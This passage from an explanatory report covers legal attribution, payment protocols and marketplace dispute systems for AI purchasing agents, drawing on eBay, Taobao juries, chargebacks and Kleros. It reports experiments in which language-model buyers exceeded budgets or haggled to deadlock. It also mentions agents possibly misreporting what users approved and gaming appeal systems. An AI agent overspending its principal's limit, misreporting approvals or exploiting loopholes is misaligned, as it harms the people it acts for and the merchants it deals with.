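Under the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it or because its terms are in computer code, even if the system is non-deterministic. Article 7 covers how a system's action is attributed to a person. If the parties agreed on a procedure for this, it governs. Otherwise, the action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A surprising result is no reason to deny attribution, so the buyer of the supplier records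 could not get out of the deal by saying that the agent had acted on its own. Attribution does not displace the law of agency, and other rules determine who is liable.

Article 8, which states can leave out, covers unexpected actions. A party cannot rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. If the buyer's agent paid 4,000 dollars for the file instead of 40, the seller would probably have to return the money. If the agent paid 40 dollars despite a limit of 25, the seller could probably keep it, because the seller could not have told from the price that anything was wrong.

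The drafters left judges to identify the relevant factors in each case and did not choose between the majority and Mance. They had considered a rule on how to establish a person's state of mind, which might have pointed judges to how the system was programmed and the circumstances in which someone used it. Article 8 seems closer to Mance's view, because it concerns the particular action and not the programmer's general plan. But it leaves unclear whether a principal who was asleep "should have known" something that only its software could detect.

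The Model Law also leaves out claims against the company that supplied the AI system. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls developers who design and market agents "shadow principals", because they keep influencing an agent after someone else starts using it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises Lee's argument that agency law has no category for such developers, so courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them. Lee would adapt existing duties, such as an agent's duty of loyalty, to account for developers.

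Companies don't have to wait for legislation, since parties can override both articles by agreement. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard clauses for the European Law Institute, and the May 2026 version of their *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* is still a working draft.

### What signed records can prove

Better evidence would make many of these questions easier. Merchants have a direct interest in such evidence because they usually bear the loss when a cardholder denies authorising a payment and they cannot prove otherwise. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) asks how a merchant could prove authorisation when an agent started the payment.

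Google's payment protocol for agents, AP2, relies on mandates, cryptographically signed records that reveal any later tampering. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes three in the launch version. An intent mandate recorded the user's request, a cart mandate recorded approval of the final basket, and a payment mandate showed the payment network that an agent had placed the order. More than 60 firms backed the launch, including Mastercard and PayPal.

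The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has one mandate for what the user is buying and a linked one for the payment, each with its own receipt. According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, the agent prepares the mandates, but a separate interface without AI shows them to the user and collects the signature. This makes it harder for an agent to misreport what its user approved. The interface helps less if the agent buys while the user is away, as with the supplier records, because the user can only have signed instructions in advance.

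A signature proves that the user approved certain words, but the user may have meant something different by "deduplicated" than the seller did. It therefore falls short of the "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent" that AP2 is meant to provide so that nobody has to rely on interpreting a language model's output.

The Legal Context Protocol's developers group Mastercard's Verifiable Intent with AP2's mandates as ways of establishing what an agent may do, through spending limits, the scope of the delegation and the chain of authorisation from the consumer. They point out that neither records the seller's terms or an agreed procedure for disputes, a gap their own protocol is meant to fill.

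A consortium that includes the American Arbitration Association and the technology company Integra Ledger launched that protocol on 24 June 2026, according to Four Pillars. The seller puts a small file in a standard place on its website, where a visiting agent can find the terms of sale. The protocol identifies the terms by a fingerprint of their text, records that the agent accepted them, and ties them to the payment. If the seller later rewrites its terms, either side can show which version applied. But the fingerprint can only confirm that a copy is genuine, and the system deliberately does not store private terms, so parties who use them need to save their own copies.

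The seller's file can also name a procedure for disputes. One option sends them to the American Arbitration Association, whose awards are enforceable in more than 170 countries under an international treaty, according to the Legal Context Protocol's documentation. An award is still of little use if nobody can find the principal it was made against.

If the two agents had used all these systems, a judge would have the following evidence about the supplier records:

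| Question | AP2 or Verifiable Intent | Legal Context Protocol | Still for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was behind the buyer's agent? | Whose key signed the mandate | Who accepted the terms | Whether the signer was the real principal, if nobody checked |
| Could the agent spend 40 dollars? | The 25-dollar limit, if the user signed one | Nothing | Whether the seller could reasonably rely on the agent anyway |
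| What did the agents agree? | What the order was for, and its price | The version of the seller's terms that applied | What "deduplicated" meant |
| Did the seller perform? | That checkout and payment took place | Any standard of quality in the terms | Whether 6% was too many |
| What is a fair remedy? | Nothing | The governing law, the procedure and any agreed refund | How much of the 40 dollars to return |

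The records are most useful on the question of authority, where the buyer might otherwise have to produce old chat logs. They add almost nothing on performance, because the buyer and seller already agree that the sale took place and the file arrived.

### Will courts have to improvise?

Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman doubt that markets will produce the necessary legal infrastructure on their own, according to the American Arbitration Association's summary of their 2026 paper, *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*. They predict that without it, courts and regulators will decide disputes with doctrines that nobody designed for autonomous agents, probably with costly, fragmented and unpredictable results. Online shopping became dependable because it developed legal and operational structures in which people were central to consent, accountability and enforcement.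 Agents trade much faster and with far less human involvement. McCormack and Hoffman therefore want the companies building agent commerce to work out the rules deliberately, together with the institutions that support it. McCormack's association, one of those institutions, helps maintain the Legal Context Protocol and would hear some of the resulting cases, so it stands to gain if companies take this advice.

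Others think ordinary contract and agency law can resolve these disputes. FBT Gibbons concedes that AI agents spread browsing, reviewing and clicking across time and different systems, which makes it harder to say when a principal agreed to what, but maintains that existing doctrine still offers some guidance. UNCITRAL likewise assumed that existing law could deal with unexpected outputs, and some of its drafters worried that a special rule might interfere with basic concepts of national law.

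Past cases give this view some support. In a 2007 English case that the Singapore Court of Appeal found helpful, software issued insurance policies automatically, and the policies bound insurers who did not yet know about them. English judges had earlier worked out when a driver using a car park ticket machine enters a contract. The Singapore court also used a case about oats to help resolve a cryptocurrency dispute.

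*Quoine* can also support McCormack and Hoffman's position. The court found its answer in old law, but only after nearly three years, a trial and an appeal on which the judges disagreed. That answer was for deterministic programs. The parties could justify the effort for thousands of bitcoin, but nobody would do the same for a 40-dollar file. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, courts had yet to apply agency law to autonomous AI systems as of October 2025.

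Hoffman observes in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) that courts have historically adapted their doctrines to new technology one case at a time. That takes a steady supply of cases, and most disputes between agents will be too small to bring to court. Arbitration won't supply the missing precedents, because awards are mostly private and do not bind later judges. Judges can probably reach a defensible answer to most disputes between agents under existing law, but getting that answer may cost the parties far more than the deal was worth.

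### Deadlock, overspending and lopsided deals

Some disputes arise from the negotiation itself. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models by having them bargain over 50 real cars, houses and electronics products. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The seller knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer had a budget, set at one of five levels from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. They could negotiate for up to 30 rounds.

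Some buyer agents kept haggling until the rounds ran out, even after the seller had named its lowest price. The worst case was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, when it had a low budget. A judge seldom has anything to decide after such a deadlock, because without an agreement neither principal normally owes the other anything. Each has lost only time and computing costs.

Overspending is more likely to cause a dispute. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and the other seven models in 0.4% to 4.8%. None overspent when the budget was at or above the retail price. Sellers sometimes sold below cost. All nine models are old, and current ones may well follow a budget more reliably, but even a rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 broken budgets in a million purchases.

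A principal would do better to have its payment provider block payments over the agent's limit than to show the limit to the seller. Showing it would help the principal in a dispute, since a seller who had seen the 25-dollar limit could hardly claim to have believed that the agent could spend 40. But it would also weaken the agent's bargaining position. In the experiment, buyers with large budgets sometimes paid more than the retail price, often after the seller had asked for their budget and then based its offers on that figure.

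Bargains can also be lopsided because one side has a stronger agent. Zhu and colleagues measured this on 39 deals that every pairing of models they compared had completed. Their baseline was the price reached when DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, bargained with a copy of itself. Weaker models paid about 1% to 2% more than this when buying from DeepSeek-R1 and received about 7% to 14% less when selling to it.

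Those goods never changed hands, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told its model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a 100-dollar budget. Their agents then traded for a week without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, the larger Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total.

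Across the four markets, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. The median price was only $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to the price.

The participants barely noticed any of this. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave the deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which model had represented them, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. These were volunteers from an AI company trading small items with colleagues. People with more at stake might check more carefully,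 but they would still need something to compare the price with.

Even a principal who noticed would have a weak case, because courts do not normally undo a contract just for being a poor bargain. In Singapore, someone who wants to set aside a transaction as unconscionable must show that the other side exploited a serious weakness, such as poverty combined with ignorance. Having the cheaper AI model would probably not count as such a weakness.

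Most such losses will never become disputes. A Haiku buyer overpaid by $2.45, about the same as the $2.40 at stake in the supplier records on the proportional reading. The buyer of the records can count the duplicates and complain, but to do the same, the Haiku buyer would have had to know what a buyer represented by Opus would have paid. Anthropic found the difference only because it put the same goods through four markets and knew which model had represented whom. A marketplace that recorded prices and models might find a similar pattern across thousands of sales, but a judge who hears only the cases people bring would not.

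## What have online marketplaces learned from handling mass disputes?

Online shoppers were disputing 40-dollar purchases with strangers long before AI agents could buy anything. In 1999, the marketplace eBay linked to an experimental dispute service from its website. Ethan Katsh, who ran the service, recalls in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *The Evolution of ODR (video extract)* that it received about 200 disputes in two weeks, more than anyone had handled online before. Large marketplaces have since handled millions a year. The parties were people and firms, so the lessons may need adjusting for agents.

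### eBay and PayPal

In 2003, eBay took this work in-house and put Colin Rule in charge. The disputes were over anything from a $5 magazine to a $50,000 car and averaged about $100, as Rule recounts in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (2017). Even 1,000 skilled mediators could not have kept up, so Rule's team wrote software to guide the parties and left exceptional cases to people.

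The software first asked the buyer whether the item had never arrived or differed from its description. If it differed, the software asked whether it was broken, counterfeit or just the wrong colour. It then used the answers to write the buyer's first message to the seller. Buyers couldn't add their own words, because eBay's data showed that an angry opening usually set the tone for the whole exchange. The seller, who had a reputation to protect, could write freely. If they couldn't agree, either side could take the case to eBay or to PayPal, the payment company eBay then owned, for a ruling. Rule's team thought a ruling had to be available, because a seller who already has the money can gain by stalling.

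Software handled complaints about unpaid items without staff. After the seller reported a buyer, the buyer had seven days to pay, show that they had already paid, or refuse. The seller could then close the case and give the buyer a strike, and too many strikes in a short time led to suspension. Buyers could appeal, but they didn't know that the software automatically granted every first appeal. Since 98% of appeals were first appeals, staff had to read only a few thousand appeals a year from millions of cases.

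eBay is often said to handle more than 60 million disputes a year and to resolve 90% of them with software. Both figures trace back to Rule, who built the system. The 60 million appears in a law review article by Rule (2013), and the 90% in Rule's undated slides, kept by the US National Archives. When Rule repeated the 60 million in 2017, he cited a 2015 BBC story in a footnote. The figures therefore describe eBay as it was about a decade ago or earlier.

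They also fit poorly with other numbers in the 2017 article. Rule says about 1% of purchases go wrong, which would mean 6 billion purchases a year. With eBay's annual sales at 80 billion dollars, the average purchase would be about 13 dollars, but the average dispute involved 100 dollars' worth of goods. Perhaps expensive purchases go wrong far more often, or perhaps the numbers come from different years and ways of counting. "Tens of millions" is a safe reading of the total, but the 1% is not a reliable estimate of how often purchases go wrong.

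The 90% includes cases in which the buyer and seller reached their own agreement through the forms, so an algorithm did not rule on all 54 million. Rule's slides describe most cases as ending amicably. The remaining 10% would still have been 6 million cases a year. eBay confirmed to ChannelX that software did make some of the rulings (*Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes*, 2015). ChannelX's examples of cases an algorithm can easily judge, such as a missing payment or a parcel without tracking, are all checkable disputes.

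eBay also prevented disputes by changing its listings. Buyers and sellers kept arguing over who should pay to send an item back, so eBay had sellers state their return terms in more detail and showed these more prominently to buyers. Disputes about returns fell by almost 30% in the following quarter. This is internal data without a control group, but the method suits agents well. A marketplace that had seen a few hundred arguments over the word "deduplicated" could add a field to its order form for the permitted share of duplicates. The buyer and seller of a single file would have had no such warning.

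### Alibaba's juries

Alibaba, the Chinese company that runs the marketplaces Taobao and Tmall, let its users judge some disputes. From 2012, a buyer whose seller refused a refund could choose between customer service and the Public Jury, a panel of volunteer buyers and sellers. Jurors needed a year's membership and a good credit record, and had to pass an exam. They saw the evidence without names, voted separately and earned experience points instead of money. *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms* (Kwan, Yang and Zhang) reports that by the end of 2018, 1.7 million jurors had cast over 100 million votes on 16 million cases. Those totals include cases that Alibaba brought, for example over abusive reviews. Juries handled only a minority of Taobao's disputes, at least early on. In 2014, they settled about 730,000 of the 7.1 million disputes resolved online, according to *Self-Regulatory ODR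 in China's e-Commerce Market* (Lin, 2025).

Kwan and colleagues examined all 618,329 disputes between buyers and sellers that juries decided from June 2016 to February 2018. During the months when a win required seven votes, the median case took 73 minutes, compared with three to four days for Taobao's staff. When a win required 16 votes, the median was 22 hours, though Alibaba had also changed how many cases it sent out.

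Four in five jurors were buyers, and sellers complained that this put them at a disadvantage. Comparing votes within the same case, Kwan and colleagues found that seller jurors were about four percentage points more likely than buyer jurors to side with the seller. Among complete beginners the gap reached 23 points, but it almost disappeared by the time jurors had a typical amount of experience. In simulations, the bias changed no more than 2% of outcomes. The study could not measure accuracy because there was no independent right answer to compare the verdicts with.

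The most active 1% of jurors cast more than 70% of the votes, and about half of all votes came from people who had already judged some 10,000 cases or more. Kwan and colleagues propose sending a case only to experienced jurors once the first few votes show that it is close, and leaving the clear cases to beginners. In simulation, this reduced the effect of bias by at least 40%.

The juries have since shifted within Alibaba. Taobao's main site used them widely by 2020, and the company's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, now uses them frequently, according to Liu in *You Be the Judge*. On Xianyu, 17 users have 24 hours to vote, and nine votes decide the case. Lin reports complaints that some jurors vote without properly reading the evidence. A jury for Xianghubao, a health-cost sharing scheme in the same group, ended when the scheme closed in January 2022 under tighter government policy. eBay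 had also tried a community court, starting in India in 2008. It failed, which Lin attributes to a shortage of jurors.

Juries on different platforms can produce very different results. In the median Taobao case, two-thirds of the votes went to the buyer. *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,000 cases from an unnamed platform with 17-person juries, where sellers won 62.6% of the time even though buyers had submitted more than twice as much evidence. Recruiting a jury there typically took several days, so Taobao's 73 minutes depended on a huge pool of willing volunteers, which a new marketplace for agents would not have. Some blockchain courts pay their jurors instead.

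### Chargebacks

A buyer who paid by card can bypass the marketplace. In a chargeback, the cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, and that bank takes the payment back through the merchant's bank. The issuing bank must file the complaint under a code set by the card network. Visa's code 13.1 covers goods that never arrived, 13.3 covers goods that were defective or not as described, and 10.4 covers fraud in purchases made without the physical card. Each code has its own conditions and list of evidence that can defeat the claim. The merchant can accept the loss or send in that evidence. If the banks still disagree, the card network decides. The loser pays fees of several hundred dollars, so taking a dispute over a 40-dollar sale that far makes no sense.

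Rule codes work best when the facts can be checked. Since 2023, Visa has let merchants defeat some fraud claims by showing two earlier, undisputed purchases on the same card that match the contested one on details such as the device or internet address. A match is reasonable evidence when a person shops from the same laptop each time. If an agent shops from a company's servers, a match may show only that the same service placed all three orders.

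In the dispute over the supplier records, the buyer would file under 13.3 and attach a list of the 600 near-duplicates, and the seller would reply by quoting the order. The buyer could choose to dispute only part of the price, which the basic ERC-8183 escrow doesn't allow. But the bank would still have to decide what "deduplicated" meant.

Payment processors in the United States commonly charge the merchant 15 dollars or more for each chargeback, and a merchant with too many can face fines or lose the right to accept cards. On a 40-dollar sale, giving in is often cheaper than contesting the chargeback. Some buyers exploit this by keeping the goods and denying that they ordered them, which merchants call friendly fraud. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely, and many come from companies that sell protection against it. Banks also struggle to tell a liar from someone who has forgotten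 a purchase. Agents will probably make honest mistakes more common, since a principal who doesn't recognize a purchase their agent made may report it as fraud.

Stablecoin payments have no built-in chargeback, so an agent that uses them depends on the seller for a refund unless the money is in escrow.

### Three systems with different fates

The Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) dates from 1999 and lets trademark owners recover web addresses that others have registered and used in bad faith. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a public body, handles small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, along with condominium, vehicle accident and some other disputes. The European Union's platform, which opened in 2016, passed shoppers' complaints on to traders.

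| | UDRP | Civil Resolution Tribunal | EU platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the other side stop the case by refusing to take part? | No | No | Yes |
| Who decides? | One or three outside experts | A tribunal member, if the parties can't agree | A dispute body that both sides had to accept |
| Who carries out the ruling? | The company that registered the address | The courts, if the loser doesn't comply | Nobody at the platform |
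| Cases a year | 8,476 decisions in 2025 | About 8,800 disputes | About 200 reached a dispute body |

The UDRP total comes from Domain Name Wire's *UDRP cybersquatting decisions fall in 2025* (2026), which reports a 0.9% fall and excludes settled cases. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the largest of the five organisations that hear these cases, has resolved over 80,000 in 25 years. A WIPO case with one expert costs the trademark owner 1,500 dollars for up to five addresses, which is reasonable for valuable names but far too much for a dispute over a 40-dollar file.

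European law required online sellers to link to the EU platform from January 2016. Rule welcomed this at the time, according to EcommerceBytes. But the platform only forwarded each complaint to the trader, and it closed the case if the two sides hadn't agreed on a dispute body within 30 days. The European Commission's own figure of 200 cases a year leaves out disputes that traders settled directly with customers, so it somewhat understates how much good the platform did. The EU closed the platform on 20 July 2025.

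### Control of the money

The systems that lasted reach their rulings in very different ways. eBay used staff and software, Alibaba used volunteers, banks apply codes, and UDRP experts write reasoned decisions on domain names. In all four, someone can move the money or the asset without the loser's cooperation. Taobao can freeze the disputed payment or take a refund from the seller's deposit. A registrar transfers the domain name unless the loser goes to court within ten business days.

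The EU platform had no such power, and traders could ignore it. Either weakness alone might have made it fail. The Civil Resolution Tribunal doesn't hold the money either, but its decisions are enforceable like court orders, so it can rely on the state to enforce them. These few cases can't prove that control matters more than the form of the ruling, but they show that very different kinds of judges can work when someone has control.

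This lesson applies to agents almost unchanged, and it matters more for them because their principals can be hard to find. An escrow provides the control, but only while it holds the money. Liu describes how the market for seeds on Taobao collapsed. Alipay, the group's payment service, held the buyer's money for at most 15 days, but a buyer of rose seeds needs months to find out whether they are genuine, so counterfeits flooded the market.

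The supplier records could have the same problem. The duplicates are visible on the first day, but the buyer might not discover wrong phone numbers until its sales staff start calling a month later. By then, the three-day objection period in BNB Chain's escrow would have ended. Taobao's deposits are one solution. The seller can collect each payment promptly while the marketplace keeps a separate sum for later claims. The deposit has to be large enough to cover what a dishonest seller could take before leaving. Liu notes that banned Taobao sellers can return under someone else's identity card, and replacing an agent's identity is much easier.

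### Cases that end before a ruling

The Civil Resolution Tribunal provides better evidence than eBay that most disputes never need a judge. Everyone starts with the Solution Explorer, a free online tool that asks about the problem and offers legal information and template letters. According to the tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025), people used it 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and only 25% of these uses led to a claim. After a claim is made, the parties can negotiate online, and then a case manager tries to help them agree. In most kinds of cases, the tribunal usually refunds its fees if they do. A tribunal member decides only the issues the parties haven't settled.

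The tribunal infers that many of the other 75% solved the problem themselves. Some probably did, but others may have learned they had no case or decided it wasn't worth the trouble. The tool counts all of these outcomes the same way. eBay's 90% figure has a similar weakness, since staff also didn't have to decide a dispute if the buyer gave up.

Settling cases early also doesn't guarantee speed. New disputes at the Civil Resolution Tribunal rose by 66% in three years while its budget didn't keep up, and the average time to resolve one went from 208 to 277 days in the latest year. One of its monthly reports from 2026 listed 6,648 open small claims and 635 new ones, a backlog equal to more than ten months of new claims at that rate. Even claims that would settle have to wait if there are too few case managers to help the parties talk.

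Agents could use the same steps. The first might be a program that counts the rows and compares the file with the order, and the second might be a short negotiation between the two agents. But agents may settle or abandon cases at different rates than people do.

### The advantage of repeat players

Rule concluded that sellers on eBay had a systematic advantage over buyers because they used the dispute process repeatedly and had more resources. A seller who has been through 50 disputes knows what evidence to keep. Sun, Liu and colleagues suggest this advantage as one explanation for sellers' high success rate in the 6,000 cases they studied, though the sellers may simply have been right more often.

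The party that files the case can also gain from choosing who hears it. Under the UDRP, the trademark owner picks the organisation that will appoint the expert. Rule describes cases going to whichever organisation seemed friendliest to complainants, while those with a more balanced record got little work. WIPO now leads, but its rivals still issue about 44% of decisions, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025*. We can't tell from market share alone whether trademark owners choose WIPO for the quality of its decisions or because they expect it to favour them.

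eBay had this problem in mind when it built a system for contested reviews of car sales. Sellers had complained that some buyers threatened to leave a bad review unless they received something extra. In these cases, the repeat player was in the weaker position. A seller with ten sales a month could lose over a thousand dollars in business from one bad review, while the buyer would not need another car for years. eBay passed the complaints to three outside firms in rotation, so that nobody could choose a friendly one. It charged 130 dollars per complaint to discourage sellers from contesting every bad review. A review that failed the test stayed visible with a note attached but no longer counted towards the seller's score.

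The same risk arises under ERC-8183, where the buyer names the evaluator. Rotating evaluators would help there too, as long as neither party controls the list.

In disputes between people, the repeat player is usually the seller. When agents do the buying, it could instead be the company that runs them. If 100,000 of its agents file complaints, the company can learn which wording wins most often and give it to all of them overnight. A lone seller would then face an opponent with far more experience than any eBay merchant. Rule found that users tested each new system for loopholes as soon as it launched. Some sellers falsely reported sales as cancelled to get their fees back, until eBay started asking buyers to confirm. The automatic approval of first appeals survived because buyers didn't know about it, but agents that share what they learn would soon find it.

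### Would agents complain more and settle less?

People let many small losses go because complaining takes effort. An agent can file a complaint in seconds for a fraction of a cent, so it might contest every near-duplicate. US federal courts may already show the effect of easier paperwork. In a study of 4.5 million federal civil cases, described in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), the share brought by people without a lawyer rose from 11% in 2022 to 16.8% in 2025. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools but doesn't prove that they caused the rise.

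Domain name cases did not surge in the same period. WIPO received 6,192 in 2023 and 6,282 in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). Parties were using AI in these cases too, and one WIPO panel warned in 2025 that AI-written pleadings "are unlikely to inspire confidence" unless somebody has carefully checked them. The 1,500-dollar fee may have kept the numbers down, but trademark owners mostly have lawyers already and had less to gain from AI drafting.

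Agents might settle disputes more often than people do, or less often. They don't take offence, so they have less need for eBay's carefully worded first messages, and they can exchange ten offers in a minute. But some human disputes settle because one side is tired of them, and agents don't tire, so they can keep refusing. Similarly, some buyer agents in Zhu, Sun and colleagues' bargaining experiment haggled until the rounds ran out. A marketplace for agents would need a firm deadline for negotiation and a rule for what happens when it passes.

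People may also value being heard. Lin cites a finding by Rule that eBay users who settled their disputes later spent more than those who won a ruling. The two groups may have differed to begin with, so the settlement might not explain the spending. An agent gets nothing from being heard, though its principal might. But Rule also found that most eBay users wanted a fair result with as little effort as possible, and someone who learns about a 40-dollar dispute after it is over will probably care even less about having had a say.

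Changes in the complaint and settlement rates could multiply the number of cases needing a ruling. Suppose 1,000 deliveries are faulty. If people complain about 200 of them and settle or drop 90% of those complaints, 20 cases need a ruling. If agents complain about all 1,000 and settle or drop only 70%, 300 cases do. These rates are invented, and nobody has yet published real ones for agents. A marketplace could reduce the number of cases needing a ruling by charging a small filing fee and returning it when the parties settle, as the Civil Resolution Tribunal does. eBay rejected filing fees for ordinary disputes because few people would pay 30 dollars to argue over 50. But an agent could weigh a one-dollar fee against its chance of recovering 2.40 dollars and drop weak complaints before anyone reads them.

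## What happened when paid jurors and token holders judged disputes?

Taobao's jurors worked for experience points. Kleros, a court that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, pays its jurors in cryptocurrency and takes tokens from those whose votes don't match the final ruling. UMA, the service BNB Chain first used for contested agent jobs, lets holders of its token vote. So far, both have mainly handled disputes over people's bets, insurance claims and lists, and hardly any between agents that hired one another. But an evaluator contract could send a dispute between two agents to either Kleros or UMA.

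### How Kleros draws and pays a jury

Anyone can become a Kleros juror by buying the court's token, PNK, and staking it, which means locking it up as a pledge. Jurors stake in courts for particular subjects, such as insurance or website quality. According to *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021), the contract in dispute specifies the court, the number of jurors and the possible rulings. The software then draws jurors at random, in proportion to their stakes. A juror with 2% of the tokens staked in a court has a 2% chance of getting each seat, and can get more than one.

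The jurors read the evidence both sides uploaded. Where the court uses secret ballots, each juror first submits a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the vote combined with a random number, and reveals the vote only after voting closes. This prevents jurors from copying each other's votes or changing their own after submitting the hash. A juror who never reveals the vote loses at least as much as one who votes for the losing side.

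Suppose the escrow for the supplier records had named Kleros, with three jurors. Each juror's fee is $5, and each has $10 worth of PNK at risk. (These amounts are invented. Each court sets its own and pays the fees in ether.) Two jurors vote to refund the buyer and one votes to pay the seller, so the buyer gets the $40 back. The juror in the minority loses the $10 deposit and earns no fee. The other two keep their deposits and split the $15 in fees plus the lost $10, so each earns $12.50.

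If the seller appeals, a new panel with twice as many jurors plus one hears the case. Panels grow from 3 jurors to 7, 15, 31 and 63 with successive appeals, and the fees grow with them. Seven jurors cost $35. If those seven side with the seller, the seller gets the $40, and Kleros also settles the first jurors' pay by the final ruling. The two who voted for a refund lose their $10 deposits, and the juror who voted for the seller collects both deposits and all $15 in fees, for a total of $35. A juror's pay therefore depends on the last panel's decision, and that panel may not exist yet when the juror votes.

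Kleros can also offer rulings that the basic ERC-8183 escrow lacks, such as a partial refund, if the parties list them in the contract beforehand. Listing too many options can split the vote, because the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. If three of seven jurors vote to pay the seller in full, two vote for a refund of $2.40 and two vote for a refund of $4, the seller gets everything, even though the other four wanted a refund. Lesaege and colleagues propose letting jurors rank the options instead.

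### Why would a juror read the evidence?

Like evaluators, jurors paid a flat fee have no reason to read the case file, a weakness that *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) points out. Kleros addresses this with an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The booth is better than other places only because each person expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such answers focal points.

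Kleros is designed to make the truth the focal point. If the supplier file had never arrived, each juror would expect the others to see this from the evidence and vote for a refund, so each would have reason to vote the same way. Jurors don't have to be honest for this to work, as long as each expects the others to vote for what the evidence shows.

Lesaege and colleagues work out when this pays. Let *M* be the number of jurors, *f* the fee for each, *D* the deposit each can lose, and *e* the cost of reading the evidence. A careful juror picks the winning side with probability *p* and a lazy one with probability *t*. If all the other jurors are careful, the average earnings are:

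careful juror: (*f* + *D*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*) − *D* − *e*

lazy juror: (*t*/*p*)(*f* + *D*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*) − *D*

In a hypothetical dispute with three jurors and a $5 fee, reading the file takes each juror $2 worth of time. If the case is fairly clear, a careful juror might be right 80% of the time and a juror who tosses a coin 50%. Without a deposit, the coin-tosser earns $3.10 on average and the careful juror only $2.96. A $10 deposit makes reading worthwhile, because the careful juror then earns $2.88 on average and the coin-tosser loses 70 cents.

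The result changes when the question is vague, so the scheme is weakest in judgment disputes. Suppose a careful juror can predict the winning side only 55% of the time because people disagree about what "deduplicated" means. With the same $10 deposit, the careful juror earns $1.63 and the coin-tosser $2.39. A larger deposit could make reading more profitable than tossing a coin again. But if careful jurors predicted no better than a coin, they would earn $2 less than the coin-tosser whatever the deposit, because they spent that much on reading.

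A lazy juror can also do better than tossing a coin if one outcome is more common. In a pilot called Doges on Trial, Kleros jurors decided whether user-submitted pictures showed the dog from the "doge" internet meme. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* reports that about 70% of all votes were for "not doge", and raises the question of whether someone could have profited by always voting that way. In the example above, a lazy juror who was right 70% of the time would make money unless the deposit exceeded about $33. A court for agents would face this problem if, say, sellers won most of its cases.

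### Is this judging or guessing?

*Guessing Is Not Judging* (2026), by Hochgürtel and the Oxford law professor Horst Eidenmüller, objects to the whole idea of deciding disputes by such votes, arguing that the result is not an arbitral award even when it happens to be right. An arbitrator asks which answer the facts and the law best support, while a Kleros or UMA voter has a financial reason to ask which answer most other voters will give. Arbitrators on a panel also argue with one another and have to give reasons, but Kleros deliberately keeps its jurors from seeing each other's votes.

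The objection is also practical, because parties would normally settle a case with an obvious answer, so the cases that reach a jury mostly lack a focal point. Kleros's designers reply that some options will still seem more likely than others, and that jurors will choose those. Hochgürtel calls this a mere assertion and adds that a focal point can be wrong. If jurors believe that most of their colleagues share a prejudice or a misreading, they can expect to earn more by voting in line with it.

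The first half of this argument is too strong, because people also dispute clear cases. A jury that reliably recognised an undelivered file would be useful against the stalling sellers that worried eBay. The second half fits the supplier records well. Any juror can confirm with a spreadsheet that no two rows are identical. Deciding whether "Harlow Fixings Ltd" and "Harlow Fixings Limited" should count as one company takes more thought, and jurors may disagree. The seller's reading, which requires only the first check, could win simply because every juror knows that the others can do that check in a minute.

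### Bribes that cost nothing

A briber can exploit the same incentives. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe devised by the computer scientist Andrew Miller. The attacker promises everyone who votes for the wrong answer the normal reward, P, plus a little more, epsilon, but pays only if that answer loses.

In Kleros, the promise also has to cover the deposit. Suppose the buyer deserves a refund for the supplier records. The seller pledges $15.50 to any juror who votes to pay the seller, due only if the refund wins, and locks up the money in a smart contract so that the jurors believe it. One juror's earnings now look like this:

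| | The other two vote for a refund | The other two vote to pay the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for a refund | +$5 | −$10 |
| Votes to pay, without the pledge | −$10 | +$5 |
| Votes to pay, with the pledge | +$5.50 | +$5 |

With the pledge in place, voting to pay the seller earns a juror more in both columns. If all three jurors care only about money, they vote that way, and the seller wins $40 at no cost because the pledge never falls due. This happens even if the jurors don't believe the attack will work.

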